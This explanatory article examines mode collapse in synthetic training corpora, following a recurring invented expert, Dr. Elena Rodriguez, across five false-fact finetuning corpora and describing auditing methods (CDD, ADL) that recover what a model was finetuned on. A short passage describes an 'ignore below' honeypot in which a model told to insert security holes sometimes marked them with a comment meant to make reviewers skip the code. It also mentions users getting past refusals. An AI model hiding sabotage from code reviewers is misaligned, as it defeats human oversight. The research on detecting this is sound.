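# Mode collapse in synthetic training data: how a language model reuses one fictional persona across unrelated subjects

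## Why separate requests produce the same invented person

Language models tend to invent the same few people. In *AI Names*, Jochen Voss (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, 100 times to name a software developer in a novel and reply with only the name. All 100 answers were "Marcus Chen".

Reusing an invented person does little harm in a single novel, but it matters more when the text is used to train other models. Developers now train many language models partly on text that another model wrote, and a character who recurs in that text can also appear in the new model's writing. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) traced one such character, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, through training documents on five unrelated subjects. This repetition is hard to notice when reading one document at a time.

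### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often 100,000 or more. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, based on the request and the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

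Temperature is a setting that changes how random the draw is. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. Suppose three first names have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, these become about 70%, 22% and 7%. At 0.5, the most likely name's probability rises to 99%.

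Raising the temperature does less to reduce repeated names than one would expect. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that their distributions share a shape, with a very steep peak over a handful of acceptable tokens and a long tail that mixes acceptable tokens with nonsense. A higher temperature moves probability out of the peak, but much of it goes to the nonsense. The setting also applies to every token in the document, not only the name. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token document has no errors about 37% of the time; at 1% per token, it almost always has at least one. Some commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, do not offer the setting (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026, *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*).

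The model does have alternatives to the answer it repeats. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to name a random US state, it ranked all the valid continuations above the invalid ones, but their probabilities were very uneven. The same unevenness presumably explains why GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world.

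The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model OLMo 3 on about 3.89 billion documents, most of them by human writers, according to *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026). A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one counts as better, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Outputs become less varied after post-training, an effect that *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured in two families of models. Finetuning means further training of an existing model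 on a smaller set of documents. It includes post-training, but the word more often refers to a later, narrower round, for instance on the regulations of one industry.

A synthetic corpus is a collection of documents that one language model, the generator, writes to train another. Developers make these collections because they are cheap and because a prompt can steer their content; Lingo and Chhajer put the cost of their own, fairly elaborate method at about 50 cents per 1,000 candidate ideas. Sometimes no other source exists. Researchers studying what happens when a model learns a false fact, for example, need thousands of articles, memos and reports that all treat the fact as true, and no human has written them. Training on such documents is called synthetic document finetuning, and the invented Dr. Elena Rodriguez comes from documents written for it.

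### Mode collapse and model collapse

In statistics a mode is a peak of a distribution, a value that occurs more often than its neighbours. Mode collapse is a model's concentration on a few outputs where many would be equally acceptable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a way to measure it. Take two independent answers to the same request. The chance that they coincide is the collision probability,

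$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. Its inverse, $1/C(p)$, is the number of equally likely answers that would coincide just as often. On this definition a model shows mode collapse when its answers coincide more often than those of the population it stands in for.

The collision probability varies widely across Voss's lists. For the software developer it is 1, so the model in effect has only one name to choose from. For "the protagonist's wife", 80 of the 100 answers were "Eleanor", and two answers match about 65% of the time, as they would with roughly one and a half equally likely names. The plumber's names are more varied. The most common, Mario Castellano, appears in only 17 answers, and the effective number of names is about 20.

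Whether 20 is low depends on the comparison. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people. On survey questions, three of the four small open models they tested repeated themselves more than human respondents did, with collision probabilities typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as high. On programming problems the results were mixed, and some models produced more varied programs than the human programmers. Collapse therefore depends on the model and the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which every valid answer should be equally likely. Neither standard fits an invented plumber very well, since there is no data on fictional plumbers to compare with and some real names are far more common than others, but the choice of standard hardly matters for Marcus Chen.

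The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one neural network produces images and a second classifies them as real or artificial. The first network can do well by repeatedly producing one convincing kind of picture and omitting the other kinds in the training data. *ReNFT* (2026) describes a similar problem in newer image generators tuned for high-scoring pictures, which turn different random starting points into a narrow set of images. Sil Hamilton's *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), a study of 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, was an early use of the term for language models. In a language model, the neglected outputs always remain possible because softmax gives every token some probability. But a name with a probability of one in a million is very unlikely to appear in a corpus of 10,000 documents.

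Mode collapse can happen in a single model. Voss's 100 developers all came from one version of Claude, with no retraining between answers. Model collapse, despite the similar name, requires a succession of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how rare events appear less often in each round of output, so the next model learns less about them, and the process converges on a repetitive model that produces only what was already common. The usual remedy is to keep human-written text in the training data.

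### Requests without memory

Developers usually request the documents of a synthetic corpus separately, often many in parallel. For each request, the model receives the instructions but none of the documents it has already produced. If a user instead asks for a list of ten software developers, the model computes the tenth name from text that includes the first nine, which makes a repeat unlikely. In ten separate requests, the model draws each name from the same distribution, so the same name is the most likely one every time.

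Lingo and Chhajer measured how repeats build up by having GPT-5-mini write exam questions in 200 separate batches of five, then comparing the questions by meaning. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the subject makes a large difference. Lingo and Chhajer call this a progressive loss of diversity, which could mislead because the probabilities are the same at batch 200 as at batch 1 if nothing carries over between requests and the prompt stays the same. The number of earlier questions that a new one can match is what grows. Lingo and Chhajer also point out that a crowd of human writers would avoid much of this repetition without trying, because the writers differ from one another.

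The model chooses an expert's name only once per document. It samples "Elena" when the expert first appears, and because the name is then part of the context, later mentions repeat it with near certainty. A report that names its expert fifteen times therefore contains one random choice and fourteen copies of it. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, describe a name as a single decision that propagates through the whole story. Counting documents or characters is therefore more sensible than counting mentions, which would mostly measure how often each document repeats a name.

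Suppose a generator has a 30% chance of giving its expert one particular name, and a developer sends it 10,000 separate requests. The name will appear in about 3,000 documents, rarely more than 100 above or below that. Yet each document looks normal on its own, because an expert needs a name, and someone reading a report on drug approval can't tell from it that a doctor of the same name also appears in a report on concrete.

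Spot checks catch only the most frequent repetition. Someone who reads ten of the 10,000 documents, picked at random, has about an 85% chance of seeing the name at least twice and may begin to suspect a pattern. If the generator uses the name in only 1% of documents, it still appears in about 100 of them, but the same reader has less than half a percent chance of seeing it twice.

Automatic checks have the same weakness if they grade documents one by one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that in mode collapse generally, repeated outputs score well on every measure applied to them individually, and the fault appears only in measures of the whole distribution, such as diversity. Most training pipelines do not include such measures. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, the problem persists because post-training improves the answer a casual user sees, while the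 loss of variety shows only across a whole corpus.

### Why researchers count names

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) write in *The Ghost Couple* that models default to a small set of probable names when a request for a fictional expert doesn't specify one. A generator's default persona is the person it invents most often under these conditions. To find a model's defaults, Brzozowski and Chung sent it 30 different prompts for a fictional expert at a temperature of 1.0 and searched the answers for names. Counting names takes little more than a text search, and two people will agree on whether "Elena Vasquez" appears in a document, whereas they might disagree about whether two plots are the same.

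Names are also useful because a document's subject rarely dictates them. A report on baking has to mention ovens, so we can't learn anything about the generator from a thousand baking reports that all mention them. But a person in those reports could as easily be called Ingrid or Tomasz as Elena. When one name recurs across unrelated subjects, the most likely source is the generator. Sometimes the request limits which names are plausible. Voss also asked for a woman living in York, in the north of England, where English-sounding names were to be expected. But the location doesn't explain why all 100 women were named Eleanor, half of them Eleanor Hartley.

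Counting names misses other kinds of repetition. Hamilton and Mimno, who requested 20,000 stories separately from four models, found that settings and professions recur along with the names. Elias, for example, is very often a lighthouse keeper. Repeated phrases are harder to catch because an analyst has to know which ones to look for. *Synonymix* (2026) reports on life stories that a model wrote for simulated people. The facts differed from person to person, but "fluorescent lamp" and "kitchen floor" kept reappearing, even after the researchers asked the model for less probable life stories.

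## Dr. Elena Rodriguez in five unrelated training corpora

The documents that mention Dr. Elena Rodriguez come from research on synthetic document finetuning. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for teaching a model false facts this way. If a model knows how to make a poison, a developer could train it on wrong instructions, so that a user who gets past its refusals learns nothing useful. Wang and colleagues tried this with ricin and three other dangerous subjects, and the model almost always gave the wrong instructions once they got past its refusals. Another reason is that researchers sometimes need an experimental model with particular beliefs about its own situation.

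In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to train models on 24 false facts. This worked better than putting the false fact in the model's instructions or editing its weights directly. The models usually applied the false fact to related questions and kept to it when challenged, but did so less reliably when the fact contradicted basic science. Brzozowski and colleagues noticed Rodriguez in the output of models trained on five of these facts, then searched the training documents for her name.

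The method now has uses beyond false facts. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it trains Claude partly on synthetic documents that fit Claude's constitution, a statement of how the model should behave.

### From a false fact to 40,000 documents

The process starts with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. It can fill in details that the claim alone leaves open, so that the documents are consistent. If the false fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the universe context can specify whether the Earth's year has changed length.

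The universe context can also name people. Slocum and colleagues print an example for the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices in ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. In it, Dr. Elena Marconi makes the discovery and Dr. James Chen of Stanford provides some supporting brain scans. A language model seems to have chosen these names, though a person could have. The generator receives the universe context with every later request, so it only has to copy the names.

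From the universe context, the researchers derive a short list of key facts. They then use a language model to turn each key fact into documents:

1. The model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks.
2. It expands each type into more specific ideas.
3. It writes several documents from each idea.
4. It criticises each draft and rewrites it.

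The model names no one when it lists document types, but the types it chooses largely determine whether a document will need a person. A news article usually quotes someone, and an academic paper has an author. Suppose the key fact is that bakers should use frozen butter, and the model suggests a handout for a cookery course. The course would have a teacher, but the key fact doesn't identify one.

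The model could name the teacher when it expands the handout into an idea. All the documents based on that idea would then probably use the same name, making them less independent than documents from separate requests normally are. Presumably, the idea more often mentions only "an instructor" or "a leading expert", and the model has to choose a name when it writes the draft.

The model can also invent a person during rewriting. Wang and colleagues found that some drafts contained placeholders such as "[Name here]", which the rewriting removed. To remove a placeholder from a byline, the model has to supply a name or delete the byline. So the name Rodriguez could have entered some documents at this step, even if a different model wrote the drafts.

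In June 2025, two months after their original post, Wang and colleagues reported another problem with the drafts. Because of a bug, the model writing them had not received the universe context. This made some documents inconsistent, and rewriting helped less once the researchers had fixed the bug. Without that context, a model has less material to work from and may invent more of its own. It is unclear whether the five corpora with Rodriguez date from before the fix.

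The finished documents average about 500 tokens, somewhat less than a printed page. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 of them for each false fact, or about 20 million tokens. Generating that many with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, cost about $80. The researchers mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker at the top of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

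This process produces variety in the documents' formats and angles, but nothing in it varies the people.

The choice of expert also made little difference to how far Slocum and colleagues' models accepted the false fact. Acceptance was about the same whether Claude revised a finished corpus to replace the fictional people and institutions with well-known real ones, replace them with different but believable fictional ones, or remove them altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the effect on some tests.

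The researchers therefore had little reason to check the names. They did check for words expressing surprise, which were far more common in the generator's synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. This overuse mattered to them because a trained model often mentioned the false fact when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs.

### The five subjects

The cake-baking corpus recommends an oven temperature of 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, butter straight from the freezer, and a quarter cup of vanilla extract instead of the usual teaspoon or two. Slocum and colleagues class these as egregious falsehoods, along with the inverse cube law of gravity.

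Relyvrio is a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles. In the corpus, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration votes 12–0 in November 2022 to recommend it. In the documents, the drug also slows patients' decline by 37% and extends median survival by 6.2 months. According to Slocum and colleagues, the approval was in fact controversial, and the drug was later recalled.

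The software corpus is about "ignore below", a comment that programmers supposedly put in their code. According to the documents, the practice dates from the early 2000s, and reviewers are 94% more likely to skip the code that follows such a comment. Wang and colleagues devised an early version of this false fact as a honeypot, a trap to expose a malicious model. A model trying to hide a security hole would have a reason to put the comment above it, which would show reviewers where to look. When the researchers instructed a model trained on the false fact to insert security holes, it sometimes added the comment.

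The Kansas corpus concerns an August 2022 referendum on removing protections for abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters rejected the change, but in the documents they approve it by 52% to 48%, which leads to a ban on abortion after six weeks.

In the last corpus, Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and turns it into crystals that seal small cracks, so buildings grow stronger over the centuries. The researchers supplied an expert for this corpus, Dr. Marina Castelletti, who makes the discovery with her team in samples from Hadrian's Villa, near Rome. She is the only fictional person in the key facts for any of the five subjects. The Relyvrio facts mention Robert Califf, who really was the FDA's commissioner, and the facts for baking, software and Kansas name nobody.

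### How often Rodriguez appears

For each subject, Brzozowski and colleagues calculated a corpus rate, the share of training documents that mention Rodriguez by name. The last column of the table converts this rate to a number of documents, assuming the usual corpus size of 40,000.

| Subject | Rodriguez's job | Corpus rate | Documents out of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of Relyvrio | Chair of an FDA neurology committee | 56.0% | 22,400 |
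| "Ignore below" comment | Chief technology officer who writes code-review guidelines | 52.9% | 21,160 |
| Roman concrete | Archaeological materials chemist | 43.2% | 17,280 |
| Kansas abortion vote | Political communication researcher | 24.6% | 9,840 |
| Cake baking | Researcher on Mediterranean cakes | 0.5% | 200 |

The jobs come from text that Brzozowski and colleagues sampled from the trained models, so they are only indirect evidence of her jobs in the training documents. They also vary within a subject. One sample on software describes her as the chief research officer of an institute at Stanford, and one on Relyvrio describes her as the director of neurological research at a Stanford centre. For one of the baking models, a language model's summary of the samples included more than 25 different job titles. Her name seems to stay the same while her job changes to suit the document.

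At these rates, the repetition is easy to see within most of the corpora. Someone who reads ten random documents about Roman concrete has about a 97% chance of finding Rodriguez in at least two. But a recurring expert on one subject isn't suspicious, because the researchers might have put her there. Castelletti recurs for that reason, and someone reading only the documents couldn't tell which of the two scientists was planned.

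The repeated name only looks odd when someone compares subjects. A person who reads one document from each corpus except baking has about a 60% chance of finding Rodriguez in at least two unrelated professions. Slocum and colleagues usually trained a model on one false fact at a time, so they had little need to make that comparison. Their paper prints a passage of fiction from a model trained on the Relyvrio documents, and on its own the name looks like an ordinary choice there. In the passage, a Dr. Rodriguez, whose sister has died of ALS, reviews the drug's results.

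Brzozowski and colleagues used Castelletti to check their text search. They had put her in the key facts for concrete, so the search should find her in nearly all of the concrete documents and in none of the others. It found her in 98.9% of the concrete documents and 0% of the rest. The search can therefore detect a name that is common in a corpus, and the concrete documents were not mixed up with the other corpora.

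The check is weaker for the other four subjects. For instance, a search that failed to read some of the baking files would also find no Castelletti in them. A stronger test would look for a name or phrase known to be common in each corpus. A search for a full name can also miss documents that call her only "Dr. Rodriguez", so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

In the concrete corpus, 98.9% of the documents mention Castelletti and 43.2% mention Rodriguez, so at least 42.1% must mention both. The generator already had Castelletti as a named expert with a discovery to her credit, but it still added Rodriguez to about two in five documents. Supplying one name did not stop the generator from using its default name for a second person.

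A corpus rate understates how often the generator uses Rodriguez when it invents an expert, because some documents contain no invented expert. If 70% of the Relyvrio documents had one, for example, a corpus rate of 56% would mean that Rodriguez appeared in 80% of those. Some subjects also call for an invented expert more often than others, which could explain part of the difference in their rates. An article about a referendum can quote real politicians or unnamed voters, whereas a report on a new chemical reaction more or less requires a scientist. Counting the documents that contain any invented expert would show how much of the difference this explains.

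*Reading the Finetuning Prior* states in its introduction that the generator reuses Rodriguez across four unrelated subjects, but in its results section that she appears in all five. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which probably comes from the baking corpus. Rodriguez is almost absent from the baking documents and common in the other four corpora, but models trained on any of the five produce her.

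### Which Claude model chose the name

Brzozowski and colleagues attribute the documents, and therefore the Rodriguez persona, to Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized line of models, but the technical details in their appendix make this less certain.

The files released with the corpora show two stages, original generation and augmentation. Augmentation appears to be another name for the criticising and rewriting step. The settings for all five corpora specify the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for augmentation.

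The settings don't record which model wrote the original drafts for each corpus. The only clue in the released material is the default model in Slocum and colleagues' code, used unless someone selects another. Some commands default to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and others to Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, but neither default proves which model ran. Slocum and colleagues mention in a note on costs that they used Claude 3.5 Haiku to generate documents for most experiments, so Haiku may have written the drafts as well as revising them.

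Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model known to have worked on all five corpora, so it is a plausible source of the name, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the documents that Brzozowski and colleagues searched had already been augmented, then Haiku revised both the Relyvrio documents, 56% of which mention Rodriguez, and the baking documents, 0.5% of which do. The difference would then have to come from the drafts or the subject.

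The corpora also may not have come from a single batch, because the file paths for baking and software begin with "0524", apparently a date, and the other three don't. But Rodriguez appears in more than half of the software documents and almost none of the baking ones, so a difference between batches would not explain the gap by itself.

All the candidates are Claude models, so the attribution to Anthropic's family of models is fairly secure, but the attribution to Sonnet or any other single version is not. The version matters when an invented name is used to identify or date a generator, because default names change between versions and some later Claude models use Elena Vasquez more often. Comparing the drafts with their revised versions would help to show which model introduced Rodriguez. If she was already in the drafts at about the same rate, the name came from the model that wrote them.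 If she appeared mostly in the revised versions, it came from Haiku.

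## Measuring the persona in the corpus and in the trained model's output

The rate at which Dr. Elena Rodriguez appears in a corpus measures how often the generator used her. A model trained on that corpus won't necessarily write about her too, because it could learn the facts in 40,000 documents without learning the names of the experts who vouch for them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to sample text from the trained model and count how often she appears.

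Ordinary conversation is a poor way to collect those samples. A question about Relyvrio already supplies the subject, and a question about something else usually gets an unrelated answer. Brzozowski and colleagues used their own method, contrastive decoding diffing (CDD), which makes a finetuned model write more of what it learned in finetuning. They designed it for auditors who want to know what a model was taught but can't see its training data. They were looking for the false facts and also found Rodriguez.

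### How CDD works

CDD needs both the finetuned model and the base model, which here means the same model just before finetuning on the false fact. These base models were already assistants, although "base model" often means a model with no post-training. CDD also needs each model's probabilities for every possible next token. Anyone running an open model can read these, but a commercial service may reveal only the top few or none.

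An assistant normally receives a user's message between special markers that separate it from the reply. CDD leaves out these markers, so the model continues the text as if it were part of a document, and its training as a helpful assistant influences its output less.

Each sample begins with an empty text or with one of four words: "The", "In", "A" and "It". Almost anything could follow an opening like "The", so even a mild preference from finetuning can decide the subject, and the auditor doesn't have to guess it beforehand. A prompt like "The capital of France is" wouldn't reveal such a preference, because both models would write "Paris".

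From there, the two models process the same text in parallel. At each step, CDD gives every candidate token $v$ a score,

$$s(v) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(v) - \beta \log p_{\text{base}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{ft}}$ is its probability in the finetuned model and $p_{\text{base}}$ its probability in the base model. The software then samples from these scores in the usual way. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives ordinary sampling from the finetuned model. Brzozowski and colleagues set it to 1, which multiplies each token's finetuned probability by the factor by which finetuning raised it:

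$$p_{\text{CDD}}(v) \propto p_{\text{ft}}(v) \times \frac{p_{\text{ft}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

Suppose the text so far ends with "according to Dr." and the next token, "Elena", has a probability of 0.30 in the finetuned model and 0.03 in the base model. Another name, "Sarah", has a probability of 0.40 in both. Finetuning made "Elena" ten times as likely, so its weight is 0.30 × 10 = 3. The probability of "Sarah" didn't change, so its weight stays at 0.40. Between these two names, Elena's share rises from 43% to about 88%. With $\beta$ at 2, it would be about 99%.

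The multiplication can also give nonsense tokens a high weight. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand with finetuning would have a weight of 1, more than Sarah's. CDD therefore discards any token whose finetuned probability is less than $\alpha$ times that of the most likely token. Brzozowski and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so the threshold in this example is 0.04. The cutoff also removes uncommon names. A sensible name with a 3% chance can't appear at this step, and its probability goes to the more common names.

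Before CDD, other researchers used this arithmetic to make text less toxic, to keep answers close to a supplied document and, in 2025, to bring out rare harmful behaviour.

To test the method, Brzozowski and colleagues gave each finetuned model's samples to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, which described what the training documents seemed to contain. The same model then graded each description from 1 to 5 in separate runs. A grade of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as a vote count or an oven temperature. The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 finetuned models.

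Amplification matters most for the largest model tested, which has 32 billion parameters. Its average grade was 3.49 with the standard settings and 1.82 with $\beta$ at 0. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the grade fell only from 4.31 to 3.71. Much of the small model's finetuning shows in its ordinary samples, provided they start from a near-empty text, while the large model's ordinary samples cover many other subjects.

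### Comparison with the Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues had already found traces of the same five false facts inside the finetuned models. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs the base and finetuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference between their activations at a middle layer. They then translate this difference into words, or add it to the finetuned model's activations while it writes, which makes the text resemble the training documents. For one model finetuned on the false fact about baking, the most likely word in the translation was "Culinary", although the web texts were unrelated to baking.

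ADL identifies subjects well. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly described the broad purpose of the finetuning for 91% of 33 models when it had ADL's results and could ask the models five questions. Without ADL, the agent succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions.

However, a persona is a detail, and ADL recovers few details. ADL averaged 2.42 under the grading scheme that Brzozowski and colleagues applied to CDD, and CDD did better on 19 of the 20 models. ADL's description of one Relyvrio model mentions doctors' names as part of the format but doesn't give any. For the smaller models, CDD took 17 seconds on average, compared with about 48 minutes for ADL.

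Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If all the training documents share a feature, a model can improve its predictions by expecting that feature everywhere. When the researchers removed the activation difference from finetuned models, the models got worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary web text. A model might similarly learn to expect a name that appears in half the documents, although this experiment didn't look at names.

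Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one web page for every ten synthetic documents. Minder and colleagues trained their standard models without any such pages, and Brzozowski and colleagues apparently reused those models. Slocum and colleagues usually mixed in one web page per synthetic document. The output rates for Rodriguez therefore come from training conditions that favour strong traces, and a model trained on that one-to-one mixture might mention her less.

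*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a newer method that needs only the two models' logits, not their activations. It compares the logits on unrelated text and lists the tokens whose logits finetuning raised most. A variant of ADL in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) still uses activations, but it estimates how the activation difference affects the final layer, then translates that effect into words.

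### How often the trained models name Rodriguez

Brzozowski and colleagues sampled from finetuned copies of four models: Google's Gemma-3-1B, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Slocum and colleagues had finetuned a separate copy of each model on each of the five corpora, for a total of 20. Each copy produced ten samples per opening, 50 in all, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 300 tokens.

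This gives 200 samples per corpus. The output rate is the share of these samples that name Rodriguez, and the recurrence ratio is the output rate divided by the corpus rate.

| Subject | Corpus rate | Output rate | Samples naming her, out of 200 | Recurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of Relyvrio | 56.0% | 48.0% | 96 | 0.86 |
| "Ignore below" comment | 52.9% | 35.5% | 71 | 0.67 |
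| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% | 27 | 0.31 |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50 | 1.02 |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% | 98 | 98 |

Rodriguez appears in the output of all 20 models, in 3 to 40 of 50 samples depending on the model. Much of this variation is between models trained on the same documents. Among the four Relyvrio models, counts range from 5 to 40, so the recurrence ratio would range from 0.18 to 1.43, a wider range than across the first four subjects in the table. The paper doesn't list the count for each model, so it's unclear whether size or developer explains the difference.

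The 200 samples come from only four models, and samples from the same model resemble each other, so the averages are less precise than they would be with 200 independent samples. If each model counts as one observation, the standard error of the 48% for Relyvrio is at least 14 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 if the samples were independent. A fifth model trained on the same corpus could easily name Rodriguez in a quarter of its samples or in three quarters.

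Brzozowski and colleagues describe the output rates as broadly proportional to the corpus rates if baking is excluded. Across the other four subjects, the average output rate is 30.5% and the average corpus rate is 44.1%. The correlation between the two rates is 0.60, but four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about one time in five. With baking included, the correlation is slightly negative. The table shows that the trained models often name Rodriguez, but it is much weaker evidence that they name her more often when more of the corpus documents do.

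### Interpreting the recurrence ratio

Ordinary sampling from a model that had learned the corpus perfectly would reproduce the corpus's frequencies, giving a recurrence ratio of about 1. CDD isn't ordinary sampling, so a ratio of 1 here doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned those frequencies.

Amplification tends to raise the output rate of any name that finetuning made more likely, and the cutoff raises that rate further by removing less common alternatives. The 300-token limit lowers it, because the training documents average about 500 tokens and a sample can end before it reaches a name that would have come later, such as a signature. The samples also may not contain the same mixture of document types as the corpus, because the opening can affect what kind of document the model writes. A text that starts with "In" may tend to become a news report, while one generated without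 an opening may become a letter.

Because these effects depend on the settings, so does the ratio. In the example with Elena and Sarah, Elena's share was 43%, 88% or 99% depending on $\beta$, with no change in what the model had learned.

The highest possible ratio also differs between corpora, because an output rate can't exceed 100%. It is about 1.8 for Relyvrio and 200 for baking. Differences in percentage points are easier to compare. The output rate is lower than the corpus rate by 8 points for Relyvrio, 17 for software and 30 for concrete. The two rates are almost equal for Kansas, and the output rate is 48 points higher for baking.

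Brzozowski and colleagues attribute the low rate for concrete to competition from Dr. Marina Castelletti, the scientist in the corpus's key facts. Competition alone doesn't fully explain the low rate, because Castelletti is also in nearly all of the training documents, and Rodriguez still appears in 43.2% of them. But CDD may increase Castelletti's advantage. The base model would almost never have produced "Marina" as an expert's name. If the name's probability rose from 0.001 to 0.50 in finetuning, its weight would be 250, compared with 3 for "Elena" in the earlier example. Rodriguez would then appear mostly as the second person named, later in the text, where the token limit is more likely to exclude her.

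This account fits one of the published samples, a report that credits Castelletti with the discovery and ends with Rodriguez's signature. Counting the samples that name Castelletti would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report how often she appears in the model's output.

An output rate is also not an estimate of how often users would encounter Rodriguez, because a user's message goes through the chat format, usually specifies a subject and gets a reply without amplification. Brzozowski and colleagues did sample with $\beta$ at 0, but they report only the grades for recovered facts, not how often the name appeared. The short story by a Relyvrio model in Slocum and colleagues' paper suggests that she can appear without CDD, though one story is little evidence of how often she does.

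### Missing controls

We can't attribute the name to the corpus without knowing how often each model would have used it without that training. The paper doesn't report this rate for any of the four base models. One way to estimate it would be to give each base model the first lines of an FDA memo or a workshop handout and count the names it supplied. This would be a fairer comparison than sampling from "The", because a base model given only that word would seldom write the kind of document that names an expert.

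CDD still needs this control because subtracting the base model's score doesn't remove a name that was already likely under the base model. In the worked example, "Sarah" was equally likely in both models and kept its weight of 0.4. If a base model gave "Elena Rodriguez" a high probability at the top of a handout, and finetuning left that probability unchanged, the name would still appear in the samples.

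Training on altered documents would be a stronger control. Researchers could replace Rodriguez throughout a corpus with a name that the base model rarely uses, such as Ingrid Solberg, and finetune a new copy of the model on the altered corpus. If Solberg then appeared about as often as Rodriguez had, and Rodriguez disappeared, the corpus would be the source of the name. Brzozowski and colleagues report no such experiment. Suitable models may already exist, since Slocum and colleagues trained some on corpora with the fictional people replaced.

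The same paper applies CDD to ten copies of Llama-3.2-1B finetuned on multiple-choice reasoning questions, mostly about cause and effect, and doesn't mention Rodriguez appearing in their output. These copies are poor controls, however, because such questions give a model little reason to mention an expert.

The finetuned model named Castelletti, unprompted, as the discoverer of self-strengthening Roman concrete. A base model is very unlikely to have done this, so it is some evidence that names can pass from a corpus into a trained model. The more than 20,000 documents naming Rodriguez probably had a similar effect on the Relyvrio models, but the available measurements don't show how large it is.

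### The baking anomaly

About 200 of the 40,000 baking documents mention Rodriguez, but 98 of the 200 samples do. If the corpus rate is right and the documents were the only source of the name, it would be almost a hundred times as common in the trained models' output as in the documents.

Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that the documents they searched differed from the ones the models were trained on. If they searched the drafts but the models were trained on the rewritten versions, a name added during rewriting would appear in the models' output but not in the search results. They propose that a different version of the generator may have added Rodriguez more often during rewriting. Baking is the only one of the five false facts in the "egregious" category, so its corpus may have been produced differently.

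There is little evidence for this explanation. Neither the apparent date in the file path nor the rewriting model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, distinguishes the baking corpus from the software corpus, where Rodriguez is common. Haiku would have had to put Rodriguez into roughly half the baking documents to bring the recurrence ratio down to about 1. That could have happened if the drafts contained many blank bylines for it to fill.

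The released files don't record which model wrote the baking drafts, so they can't settle the question. Settling it would require both versions of the same documents and a record of which version each training run used. Brzozowski and colleagues point out the discrepancy but don't resolve it.

A rival explanation is that finetuning brought out a name that the base models already tended to produce. This is an inference, and the paper contains no test of it. A base model starting from "The" might write about anything, and its text usually doesn't call for a culinary expert. After finetuning on baking documents, it writes workshop handouts and professional guides, which call for an instructor or an author. It could then supply its own default name, much as the generator did. One baking sample, for example, is a programme for a cake workshop taught by "Dr. Elena Rodriguez, Ph.D."

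The range of fields she works in gives this explanation a little support. In the samples from one baking model, she appears as an author in molecular biology, business administration and medieval studies as well as cookery. Baking documents are unlikely to mention medieval studies, so the model seems to associate her with official-looking documents in general. But it might have learned that association from rewritten baking documents, so a mismatch could also explain the samples.

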